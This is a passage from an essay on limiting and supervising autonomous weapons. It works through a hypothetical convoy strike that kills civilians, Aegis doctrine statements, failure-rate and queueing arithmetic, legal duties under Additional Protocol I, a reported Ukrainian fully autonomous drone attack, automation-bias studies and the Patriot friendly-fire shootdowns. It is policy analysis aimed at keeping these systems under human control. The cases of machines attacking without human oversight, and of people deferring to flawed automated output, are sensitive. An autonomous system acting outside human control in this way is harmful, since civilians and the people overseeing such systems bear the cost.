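Required confirmations guard against outdated information and changes that no sensor on the weapon can detect. Air defence units already use a version of this, called *weapons control statuses*. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly; under "weapons tight", only at what it has identified as hostile; and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes that autonomous weapons operate under the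 same statuses and that the commander who sets the status be responsible for the consequences.

A "weapons tight" order would not have saved the family, because an enemy army truck already counted as hostile. A more useful rule would allow an attack only if someone had seen soldiers using the trucks in the past 15 minutes.

The last limit concerns what the weapon does when it loses contact, because news of a ceasefire can't reach it. It could carry on, stop attacking, fly home or destroy itself, though destroying itself over a village could hurt people there. The Global Hawk, an unarmed American surveillance drone, lands itself at an emergency airfield if its link fails. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) discusses the American requirement that a weapon unable to finish an attack as intended must either get further input from an operator or end the attack. A weapon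 that has lost contact can't get that input, so it has to end the attack.

The safest arrangement is a permission that expires unless someone renews it, because the aircraft then stops even if no order reaches it. The disadvantage is that an enemy can send the aircraft home by jamming its radio. That risk is acceptable on a road near villages, but not for a ship under missile attack.

### The preset rules on Aegis ships

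Aegis, the ship-defence system that the Vincennes carried, is the best-known working example of such limits. According to Work, it has an automatic mode for air or missile attacks too large for people to handle, and the crew can quickly take back control.

Crews control the automatic functions through what the Navy calls *doctrine statements*. *Fire Control Systems*, an old Navy training text, explains that each statement sets conditions and an action that follows automatically when a target meets them. A simplified, invented statement might be:

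*If an object is within 15 nautical miles, below 300 metres, faster than 500 knots and heading for the ship, and it sends no friendly or civilian signal, fire.*

The distance limits the area, and the speed, height and signals limit the type of target. The crew limit the duration by switching the statement on and off. The computer compares every object on the radar with the active statements and acts on any match.

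A doctrine statement that is safe in the open ocean could be disastrous under an air route, so crews need different statements for different places. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US specification for manuals on ship combat systems, mentions people entering doctrine by hand to adapt the automatic reactions to the threat and the surroundings. Crews can also use the system without fully automatic fire. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains ships, describes operators selecting the weapon while the computer calculates when to fire and where the missile will meet its target.

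A doctrine statement can use only what the ship's equipment measures, so it cannot include conditions such as "unless the pilot is lost" or "unless the war ended an hour ago". The method works at close range because hardly any civilian aircraft fly low and very fast towards a warship, so the measurable features are a good guide to whether the object is dangerous. They are not a good guide on the convoy road, because an army truck looks the same whoever is driving it. A ship's crew also sit beside the switch and hear the news themselves, while the aircraft may be an hour's flight from anyone who knows about the retreat.

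An equivalent statement for the aircraft would therefore need a condition about information as well as conditions about trucks:

*If an object is an army truck on the permitted stretch, at least 200 metres from any building, and someone has confirmed in the past 15 minutes that soldiers are using the trucks, and the aircraft has made fewer than four attacks, attack.*

At 08:20 the recogniser would still have identified the truck with high confidence. But anyone who looked properly at 08:15 would have refused to confirm, so the aircraft would not have fired.

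### How an order ages

Some simple arithmetic can help a commander choose the numbers. Suppose the assumptions behind her order fail at a rate of 5% an hour. The chance that they have failed after *t* hours is

1 − e^(−0.05*t*)

where e is about 2.718. This comes to 4.9% after one hour and 18.1% after four. If a supervisor catches 70% of such changes in time, 30% get past her, which leaves 5.4% at four hours. If staff also reconfirm the assumptions correctly every hour, the clock starts again each time, and the figure never rises above 30% of 4.9%, or about 1.5%.

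All these rates are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Rate of failure per hour | Failed after 1 hour | Failed after 4 hours | After 4 hours, with a supervisor who catches 70% | With the supervisor and correct hourly reconfirmation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 5.4% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 18.1% | 55.1% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

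If the supervisor catches only 40% of changes, the 5.4% in the second row becomes 10.9%.

The figures give the chance that something is wrong at a particular moment. Reconfirmation doesn't make the villagers less likely to take the trucks, but it shortens the time during which the aircraft may attack them. If the assumptions have a 5% chance of failing each hour and no supervisor checks them, the aircraft would spend an average of 22 minutes of a four-hour mission acting on failed assumptions. Hourly checks would cut this to between five and six minutes.

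Even hourly checks would have been too slow to protect the family. If the staff had confirmed the assumptions just before the army abandoned its trucks at 08:00, their next check would have been at 09:00, forty minutes after the attack.

A commander can also use the formula in reverse. If she will accept a chance *p* that the assumptions have failed, and they fail at rate *r*, the longest time she should allow is

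*t* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *r*

With *p* at 2% and *r* at 5% an hour, the limit is about 24 minutes. The supervisor who catches 70% of changes would extend it to about 83 minutes. If *r* is actually 10% an hour, both limits halve.

The rate of failure would have to come from records of similar missions. Suppose that over 200 hours of road surveillance, analysts find ten occasions on which civilians arrived, soldiers left or something else made an attack wrong, a rate of 5% an hour. With so few events, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 9.2%, which would put the four-hour figure between 9% and 31%. The supervisor's 70% would have to come from exercises in which trainers stage changes and count how many she catches. Armies don't appear to publish either kind of figure. On a new front there may be no records, and staff would do better to assume a high rate.

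The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same all morning. In the convoy example it almost certainly rises, because soldiers are more likely to abandon their trucks after two hours of air attacks than at dawn. Rates also add up, so if an order depends on four independent assumptions and each fails at 5% an hour, the combined rate is 20% an hour, as in the bottom row of the table. Reconfirming the order is of little use without new information.

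### Legal review and testing

Lawyers and testers should have set outer limits on a weapon before a commander sets any. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. The article doesn't prescribe a method, and states review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

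The phrase "some or all circumstances" allows a conditional approval. A reviewer could accept the convoy aircraft for one-hour missions over empty desert and reject it for roads near villages. The commander could then tighten those conditions but not loosen them. Boulanin and colleagues add that control at an earlier stage can't replace the judgement of the people who use the weapon in a particular attack, so a favourable review doesn't settle whether the aircraft should fly on a given day.

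Reviewers need evidence from tests about what the weapon does. Engineers first check the weapon against its specification. Ordinary troops then use it in operational testing, in conditions as close to war as the testers can arrange.

Suppose the aircraft goes through 300 independent trials without attacking anything it shouldn't. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. When no trial fails, this bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. Testers who want to show a rate below 0.1% therefore need about 3,000 clean trials.

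A commander can use the risk of error per attack to limit the number of attacks. If that risk is 1%, the risk of at least one error is 4.9% over five attacks and 18% over twenty. A commander who will accept 5% for the whole mission should allow no more than five.

The bound holds only for the conditions that the testers tried. Three hundred passes over the same trucks on one sunny afternoon are not 300 independent trials, and if no flight lasted longer than an hour, there is no evidence about the third hour. A perfect score against trucks full of soldiers is not evidence of how the system would respond if villagers were in them. The testers would have to stage such changes in circumstances, for example by having actors in civilian clothes take over the trucks halfway through a flight.

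Testers should check the limits as well. An aircraft can stay within an area limit only if it can determine its position, so testers should feed it false satellite signals and see whether it leaves the permitted area. They should also jam its radio and see whether it returns home.

Scripted exercises hide problems of this kind. In *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, Filipoff warns that scripted training can mask a decline in the US Navy's technical skills, which frequent software updates make harder to maintain. A test in which everyone knows when the ceasefire will come can hide problems in the same way.

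Technology and Society, an article by a robotics professor who used to fly US Navy fighters, argues that a weapon which attacks moving targets should be required to perform better in rigorous tests than people would in similar circumstances, including at responding to unexpected events. In 2019 the article judged that vision software was nowhere near this standard. Recognition has improved since then, but responding to unexpected events is still the harder requirement to meet.

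It also matters who checks the tests. In 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to approve test plans for major weapons and report the results to Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 46 staff, about half the previous number, and ended its contractor support. Its staffing may have changed since, but an office that small would struggle to examine many autonomous weapons closely, or to repeat the work after every update. A commander who receives a new weapon should ask whether anyone outside the programme has reviewed its tests.

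### Systems that learn in use

Three hundred trials without a failure are evidence about the version of the software that was tested. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* distinguishes static systems, which learn from fixed data before use, from *continual learning* systems, which keep updating themselves afterwards. Most AI systems are static. If a weapon keeps learning, its certificate applies to an earlier version, and nobody can tell from the trials alone how much the failure rate has changed.

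Learning could make the convoy error worse. Suppose the aircraft treats every uncorrected attack as correct and trains on the images. After 08:00 it would learn that trucks with mattresses on the roof are good targets. An enemy could also use camouflage or decoys to feed it misleading examples.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes machine learning systems in weapons as able to adapt in real time. That is true of some designs, but it is easy to overstate how common they are. Homeland Security Newswire notes that neither of this year's two best-known cases, the Ukrainian test and the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data.

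The usual remedy is to freeze the software during missions. The aircraft records what it sees, engineers use the recordings to retrain the software at the base, and testers repeat the trials before the new version flies. This makes adaptation somewhat slower, which matters if the enemy changes its camouflage every week. If an army insists that the software learn in flight, it should at least keep the operating limits in separate software that learning can't alter. The recogniser's behaviour might then change, but the aircraft would still stop at its boundary and return on time.

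### Ukraine's autonomous drone test

A report that became public on 10 June 2026 describes an attack with hardly any limits except on area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in about mid-2024 Ukrainian forces sent ten drones against Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut. In a setting their developers called "Terminator mode", the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input.

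Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave this account to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". The operators chose the area beforehand. Afterwards they sent piloted drones to look, and concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck.

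The drones had two other limits, though perhaps not by choice. Each drone destroys itself on impact, so the ten could make at most ten attacks, and a small quadcopter's battery usually lasts well under an hour. The account does not describe a narrow target type, a confirmation step or a way to call the drones back. The plan therefore relied almost entirely on the assumption that everyone in the area was an enemy soldier who was still fighting. On a front line that civilians have left, it may be reasonable to assume that everyone is an enemy soldier, but it is much less safe to assume that they are all still fighting, because a soldier can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight at any time.

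Outsiders can't check whether that happened. Ukraine's government hasn't confirmed the test, and officially it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. There is no video of the attack. Piloted drones can find bodies in a heavily shelled area, but they can't show for certain what killed them. Kokhanovskyy also makes drones, so he has a commercial interest in their reputation, although admitting to an attack that Ukrainian policy appears to forbid would be an unusual way to promote them. The report is weak evidence of how well the attack worked, though it is good evidence that someone in the industry was willing to try it.

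The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia also had no link, but its operators limited it by target type. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once a weapon loses contact, the only control left is what people entered before launch. For both weapons, that was one main limit, and nothing else would have stopped the attack if the assumption behind it had failed.

### Deciding in advance

Before launch, a commander can give a weapon instructions as well as numerical limits. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, in which the commander decides beforehand what an autonomous system may do in situations the commander won't be able to judge at the time. Devitt bases it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient records what treatment she would want if she could no longer decide for herself.

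Devitt considers three situations: one person is responsible for many machines at once, events move too fast for anyone to follow, or events move so slowly that nobody can stay alert, as on a months-long undersea patrol. In each case, commanders would prepare by working with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. A simulator can slow down a fast system so that commanders can think about each decision, and speed up a slow one so that they can see weeks of behaviour in an afternoon. They would then record what they authorise, with legal and ethical advice and without time pressure.

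A directive for the convoy aircraft might read:

- If the enemy leaves the road, stop attacking trucks until the commander renews the order.
- If people in civilian clothes appear near a truck, leave that truck alone.
- If contact fails for five minutes, fly home.
- After four attacks, wait for new permission.

The first of these would have saved the family if somebody had reported the retreat and the message had got through. Devitt offers a method but deliberately doesn't specify which limits or legal requirements a directive must contain, so the directive's quality depends on who writes it.

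The medical comparison has two weak points. A patient accepts a risk to her own body, but the people in the truck haven't agreed to any risk. And when a care directive doesn't quite fit the illness, a doctor at the bedside can talk to the family and work out what the patient would have wanted, whereas nobody is there to interpret the aircraft's instructions in this way.

Devitt's proposal is part of a wider debate about what role people should keep. Many governments and campaigners have called for *meaningful human control*, usually without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Command*, which shares its main title with Devitt's paper, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" suits machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They prefer *meaningful human command*, in which the commander sets the purpose, acceptable risk and constraints,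 and leaves the execution to others. Western armies already claim to lead people this way and call it *mission command*.

The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues draw on requires a statement of the commander's intent, which often includes constraints and assumptions. An officer can therefore use this existing statement, rather than a new form, to record what must stay true for an attack to be right.

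But mission command works because a subordinate is supposed to use her initiative when the order no longer fits the situation. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Until machines can reliably use initiative in this way, giving them more freedom under mission command makes limits more important, because they are less able than a human subordinate to adapt when an order is wrong.

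### Changes that nobody listed

One objection is that nobody can list every change that might matter. A longer directive would cover more cases, but a disaster could still come from a change it left out.

A defender of limits can reply that limits on time, area and the number of attacks don't depend on a list. The commander can tighten them until unlisted changes are rare. Suppose that such changes make an order wrong at a rate of 1% an hour. The chance of a wrong order is then 3.9% over four hours and 0.25% over 15 minutes, or about 39 orders in 1,000 missions compared with two or three.

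This reply is largely right, but short limits help with unlisted changes only if someone looks at the whole situation again before each mission and asks what has changed since the last one. Covering the same four hours would take 16 missions of 15 minutes, and each would need a fresh check. If the staff only go through their old list again, they will confirm every item and miss the unlisted change each time. The aircraft would then be attacking on a false assumption for as long as before.

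The 1% would also be hard to measure, because records contain only the mistakes that somebody discovered. If a drone without video kills a family in an otherwise empty field, the strike may be recorded as a success.

Each new limit also lets more enemy trucks through. LOCAAS was built to search a wide area for a long time, and its leaders couldn't make it safe enough without defeating that purpose. The convoy commander may face the same problem. If the only acceptable limit is ten minutes and the aircraft needs twenty to reach the road, she should find another way to stop the trucks.

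## Supervising the system and stopping an attack

A supervisor can stop an aircraft as soon as she learns that something has changed, whereas operating limits stop it only at a time or place chosen before take-off. On the convoy road, the report of the retreat arrived at 08:05, which would have given her fifteen minutes to stop the aircraft. The law also requires someone to call off an attack that has become wrong, but lawyers disagree about who must do this when nobody is watching.

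### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* lists the precautions that attackers must take. Under paragraph 2(b), they must stop an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target isn't military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Paragraph 2(a) places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Paragraph 2(b) doesn't specify who must cancel the attack, or to whom the facts must become apparent. This omission hardly matters when a pilot is watching the target, but it matters a lot when only software is monitoring it.

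On the narrowest reading, the facts must become apparent to a person taking part in the attack. If nobody was watching at 08:20, nobody would have broken the rule, and an army could reduce its duties by watching less. The wording gives this reading some support. Article 41 protects soldiers who "should be recognized" as no longer able to fight, so the drafters knew how to cover facts that an attacker ought to have noticed. They didn't do so in paragraph 2(b) of Article 57. But the rest of that article requires an army to take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to verify the target, so an army that chose not to look would probably break those rules instead.

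The ICRC holds that the duty falls on people and continues throughout the attack. Attackers must collect information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Instructions issued beforehand aren't enough on their own, because the law still requires someone to cancel the attack later if necessary. On this view, a commander could write the kind of advance control directive Devitt proposes, but couldn't use it to replace a supervisor.

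The law professor Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, gives the machine a larger role. In his view, people must keep applying the law until the attack is launched. The weapon must itself be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to evidence from outside or from its own sensors, and reviewers should test this before an army fields it. But he argues that no rule requires a human to make the judgement. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control should not be "an end in itself".

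Jensen's test is stricter than it sounds, since an aircraft that can't receive news of a retreat would probably fail it. But the test is hard to apply to the moment of the attack. At 08:20 the mattresses may be in the camera image without triggering anything in the software that would stop the attack. It seems odd to call the family's presence "apparent" to such a system, but equally odd to excuse the attack because the software was badly designed.

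It also isn't clear when Jensen's "launch" happens if an aircraft flies for four hours. If "launch" means take-off, the commander's own duty to cancel ends at 06:00. The release of each missile makes more sense as the cut-off, because the aircraft can still turn back until then. Jensen's examples of attacks that nobody can cancel are a missile in flight and a shot from a field cannon.

The most workable reading is that a fact becomes apparent when anyone in the attacking force learns it and could act on it or pass it on. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations that Jensen cites, supports this reading. It holds that important changes must reach the commander as soon as possible, and that people who didn't plan the attack must still act if they learn that the target may be protected. In the convoy example, the report of the retreat arrived at 08:05, fifteen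 minutes before the family died. It didn't mention civilians, but it showed that destroying the trucks no longer offered much military advantage, so the duty to suspend the attacks arose then.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

Some lawyers think that launching a weapon that flies for a long time and cannot be recalled is itself a breach of the duty of precaution. Jensen replies, drawing on Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, that a thrown rock cannot be recalled either. If the lack of recall made a weapon unlawful, artillery would be unlawful too.

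But a shell lands within a minute or two, which leaves little time for the situation at the target to change. The ICRC bases its argument on Article 57, which requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm. It thinks the law may require a commander to choose a weapon that someone can stop, if using one is feasible. She can't excuse failing to take a precaution by saying that her autonomous weapon made it impossible.

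Much depends on the meaning of "feasible". In a declaration in the treaty collection of WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), one of the Protocol's members interprets the word in light of the information and means available at the time. An army that had bought aircraft without radios could then argue that recall wasn't available. This is a fair argument for a poor army with nothing else to use, but a much weaker one for an army that also had radio-controlled aircraft available.

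The ICRC says users must also allow for every reasonably foreseeable change throughout the mission. In its example, which is close to the convoy case, a weapon meant for utility trucks commandeered by soldiers may strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If the commander could have foreseen at 06:00 that villagers might take the trucks, a four-hour mission with no means of recall was probably unlawful from the start. If she couldn't, the launch was easier to defend, and responsibility depended on what happened after 08:05.

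For weapons that nobody can stop, the ICRC wants an effective self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its purpose. A 1907 treaty set a precedent by requiring certain naval mines to become harmless when their users lost control of them. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its users can't understand, predict or explain its output, for example because it keeps learning after activation. Even with a recall switch, a supervisor would have trouble telling when to stop such a weapon.

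### People who surrender or are wounded

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This covers people in the enemy's power, people who clearly show they want to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided they don't fight or try to escape. Article 42 also protects aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress. It doesn't protect airborne troops, who may look much like them on camera.

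The ICRC points out that a soldier's status can change within seconds, and that there is no complete list of signs that it has changed. He may lie still, gesture incoherently because of pain, or walk towards the enemy line to get medical care. States don't even agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France regard it as an offer to surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate.

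Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks that a weapon aimed at people could break this rule if it can't recognise surrender or helplessness, particularly when an army uses such weapons in swarms, because many of the strikes would then hit people who had already stopped fighting. A supervisor can help only if she sees the person just before the strike, because approval given two minutes earlier, when he was still shooting, doesn't permit a strike after he has surrendered or become helpless.

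### States outside the Protocol

According to Wikipedia's article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. Some of these six states make several of the best-known autonomous weapons.

States that haven't ratified the Protocol are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states consistently do and accept as an obligation. The ICRC's study of customary law includes a rule that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. The Protocol is a little stricter, because it requires them to stop the attack without mentioning feasibility. In the speech that Jensen quotes, Ney referred to an obligation to take feasible precautions to protect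 civilians. An American commander who heard about the retreat at 08:05 therefore couldn't ignore it on the ground that the United States never ratified the Protocol. The dispute over what "apparent" means also applies to customary law.

### What the supervisor has to do

The supervisor of the convoy aircraft should look at what the software ignores, such as who is getting into the trucks, what is on their roofs and whether people are walking beside the road. She also needs to follow the aircraft's position, its radio link, the number of attacks it has made and the time since someone last confirmed that soldiers were using the trucks. She shouldn't spend most of her time checking the software's truck labels, because they are usually correct.

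To make sense of all this, she has to know how the weapon works. The ICRC expects users to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception would affect them.

Much of what she needs won't appear on the video. Her post should receive:

- reports that enemy units have retreated, surrendered or abandoned vehicles
- reports of civilians on the move
- news of a ceasefire, or of talks that might lead to one
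- additions to the list of places that nobody may attack
- the positions of friendly troops, and warnings of jamming or false signals

Headquarters should send these to her directly, because people further along the chain may play a warning down, as happened at Uruzgan in 2010.

She should also be able to stop the attacks without asking anyone, as should the legal adviser and any scout near the road. Only the commander should be able to restart them, after a fresh check. A mistaken stop on this road loses some minutes and perhaps a few trucks, while a mistaken attack can't be undone. On a ship under missile attack, a mistaken stop is the worse error, so the captain would want far fewer people to be able to stop the system.

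The time a stop takes is the sum of several delays:

*T* = time for the report to arrive + time to understand it + time to get permission + time for the aircraft to respond

Suppose the report takes five minutes to reach the post, the supervisor needs two minutes to see what it means, and the aircraft responds within half a minute. The attacks stop at about 08:08 if she needs no permission, but at about 08:23, three minutes after the family has died, if she must first reach a commander who is busy for fifteen minutes.

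However, the authority to stop an attack is of little use without information. Jensen retells an example by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof to show that modern attacks already spread control across many people. In it, an F-16 pilot attacks through bad weather. The pilot can't see the target clearly and hasn't gathered the intelligence or done the legal analysis, so relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The example also shows that someone can have the power to stop an attack without knowing of any reason to use it.

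### One minute per decision

If one supervisor must approve the attacks of ten aircraft, and each aircraft proposes six attacks an hour, the supervisor has 60 proposals to review every hour. That allows one minute for each and leaves no time to read reports.

Even this is optimistic, because proposals don't arrive neatly one by one. If they arrive at random, about a quarter of all minutes bring two or more. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a proposal waits before she gets to it:

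wait = *u* × *s* / (2 × (1 − *u*))

where *s* is the time she spends on each proposal and *u* is the share of her time that this takes up.

| Time spent on each proposal | Share of her time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 54 seconds | 90% | about 4 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 100% | grows throughout the shift |

If she tries to be careful and spends 54 seconds on each, the average picture is four minutes old when she looks at it, unless the system refreshes it. To keep up comfortably, she has to decide in about half a minute.

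When she is overloaded, her role determines what happens to the proposals in the queue. If she is in the loop, the aircraft wait for her approval and some trucks escape. If she is on the loop, the aircraft attack unless she intervenes, so some attacks go ahead before she has looked at them, and civilians may be killed.

A slow stop also does more damage when the fleet is larger. In the seven and a half minutes the stop took above, one aircraft would make 0.75 attacks on average, and ten would make seven or eight.

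The ten Ukrainian drones that reportedly attacked near Chasiv Yar left their operators no decisions to make after launch, so the operators had no workload but also no role in supervising the attack. Where a person still approves each target, the risk is that the approval becomes empty, as The Cipher Brief warns. Armies don't appear to publish how many proposed targets one operator handles in an hour, so the one-minute figure is only an illustration.

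### Whether people overrule the machine

Supervision also fails if the supervisor has enough time but accepts the machine's output despite reasons to doubt it. Psychologists call this tendency *automation bias*.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a quick series of eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this twelve times. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its opinions were random.

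Participants' initial identifications were correct 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds, and they became more confident. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

Participants still had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since their accuracy would have fallen to about 46% if they had changed right and wrong answers equally often. They were also less willing to change their minds when they had first seen civilians than when they had first seen enemies. In a second experiment, with robots that varied in how human they looked, participants again gave way in most disagreements.

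Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to feel grave but don't claim it resembles real targeting, and an army wouldn't knowingly field a system that guessed. Deferring to a good system is often sensible. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, the supervisor is right 72% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the system is right about 88% of the time. A supervisor who learns this from experience will tend to defer, even on the rare occasion when she has noticed something the system can't detect.

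Effects were smaller in a much larger study, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aeroplane belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong and described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

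They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. People who knew almost nothing about AI had about a 20% probability of switching to match the algorithm. The probability rose to 25% for people with a modest background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

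The 23% includes people who rightly accepted good advice, so it isn't a rate of automation bias. It also includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, so the rate in disagreements must have been higher. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, so taking advice was often reasonable. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair substitute for soldiers in a simple identification task, but that is doubtful for a trained crew, who should be more accurate than these participants were.

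More recently, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets, who were closer to the job. For three months, 41 of them worked in a command simulation with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended in writing the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians.

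Thirty cadets changed their answer towards that option, at almost the same rate with a robot assistant (49%) as with a human one (48%). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

This dilemma has no correct answer, so the study shows influence rather than error. All the cadets got advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. Still, three months of working with the assistant didn't make the cadets immune to its advice, and the robot's advice had about as much effect as a person's. The University of Pennsylvania experiment that Gupta cites supports the same conclusion. None of these studies put trained operators under a real workload, so a commander can't use them to estimate how often her own supervisor would give way.

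### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based air defence missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The Patriot tracks and classifies objects in the air by itself, but its crews could refuse to fire.

Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents partly to failures in the automatic tracking and in the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft. Established practice also favoured the automated settings, so both people and machines contributed to the accidents.

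The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. Some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so their picture of the airspace was poorer than it should have been. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

The crew had the authority and, in principle, the time to stop the attack. But they had no independent way to find out that the system was wrong, and they believed they might be under attack themselves. Nothing about the Tornado had changed to make it a target, so this isn't a case of changed context. But a supervisor on the convoy road who had only the aircraft's own video would be in a similar position.

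### Remedies and their military cost

Training is the most obvious remedy. The Patriot case suggests that crews should practise on false alarms as well as real threats. Instructors should tell them afterwards which were which, since participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study never found out when the robot had misled them. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a modest background in AI relied on it most, which is a reason to avoid very short courses, although this correlation doesn't prove that a short course would make anyone worse. Proper training takes crews and simulators away from operations, and an army at war may not think it can spare them.

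*Showing uncertainty* through a general warning may have little effect. When Horowitz and Kahn described the algorithm as thoroughly tested rather than still in testing, people switched only 1.7 percentage points more often. A confidence score would also mislead the supervisor on the convoy road, where the recogniser's score would still be 0.98. Showing when someone last saw soldiers in the trucks, and the evidence against attacking, would be more useful. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, which fits their finding that most of the cadets who followed the first advice changed their answers again after the second. However, this would give the supervisor more to read for each decision, when they already have only a minute.

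*Forced pauses* allow time for new information to reach the supervisor. If trucks are spread evenly along the 10 km stretch and drive at 60 km/h, a one-minute pause lets about one in ten leave the area before the aircraft may fire. That delay may be acceptable on a road, but it would be fatal in close-range missile defence. A pause also achieves little if the supervisor spends it working through the rest of her queue.

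The Protocol supports an *automatic stop on doubt*, since it requires that a person be treated as a civilian if there is doubt. The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose one proposal in 60 is wrong, and a rule catches half of the wrong ones but also halts 10% of the right ones. It would hold up about twelve lawful attacks for each unlawful one it prevented. The enemy could increase that number by tying mattresses to army trucks to make them look civilian. The Protocol forbids soldiers to kill by pretending to be civilians, but it is less clear that this rule covers soldiers who only want to get past the aircraft. The stop also wouldn't work if the software had no doubt, as with a truck that looks like any other.

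*Fewer systems per person* reduces the workload directly. With three aircraft instead of ten, the supervisor gets 18 proposals an hour. She could spend two minutes on each and still have 40% of her time for reports from the road. But ten aircraft would then need four supervisors at a time instead of one, or twelve instead of three over a day of eight-hour shifts. Armies buy autonomous weapons partly to reduce staffing, so this remedy gives up some of that saving. It is still probably the best use of extra staff, because pauses, better displays and training all depend on the supervisor having time to think. If only one supervisor is available at a time, the commander should fly three aircraft instead of ten.

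## Finding out what went wrong

Even a well-staffed post will sometimes fail to stop a wrong attack, and an investigator then has to find out why. She already knows the outcome, so every clue will look more obvious to her than it did to the staff at the time. She can guard against this by keeping separate accounts of what happened, what the system recorded and what each person knew.

1. Secure the records before anyone updates the software or reuses the storage.
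2. Build a timeline of the world, such as when the soldiers left and who took the trucks.
3. Build another of what the system sensed and did.
4. Build one for each person, covering which reports reached her, what her screen showed and what she did.
5. Find the moment the assumption failed, and the first moment anyone in the force could have known.
6. Look for the trace that each possible cause would have left.
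7. Take away each cause in turn and ask whether the harm would still have happened.

Suppose the records of the convoy attack show the following:

| Time | On the road | In the aircraft | Among the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The army abandons its trucks | The camera records soldiers walking into the fields, which the software ignores | Nobody in the attacking force knows |
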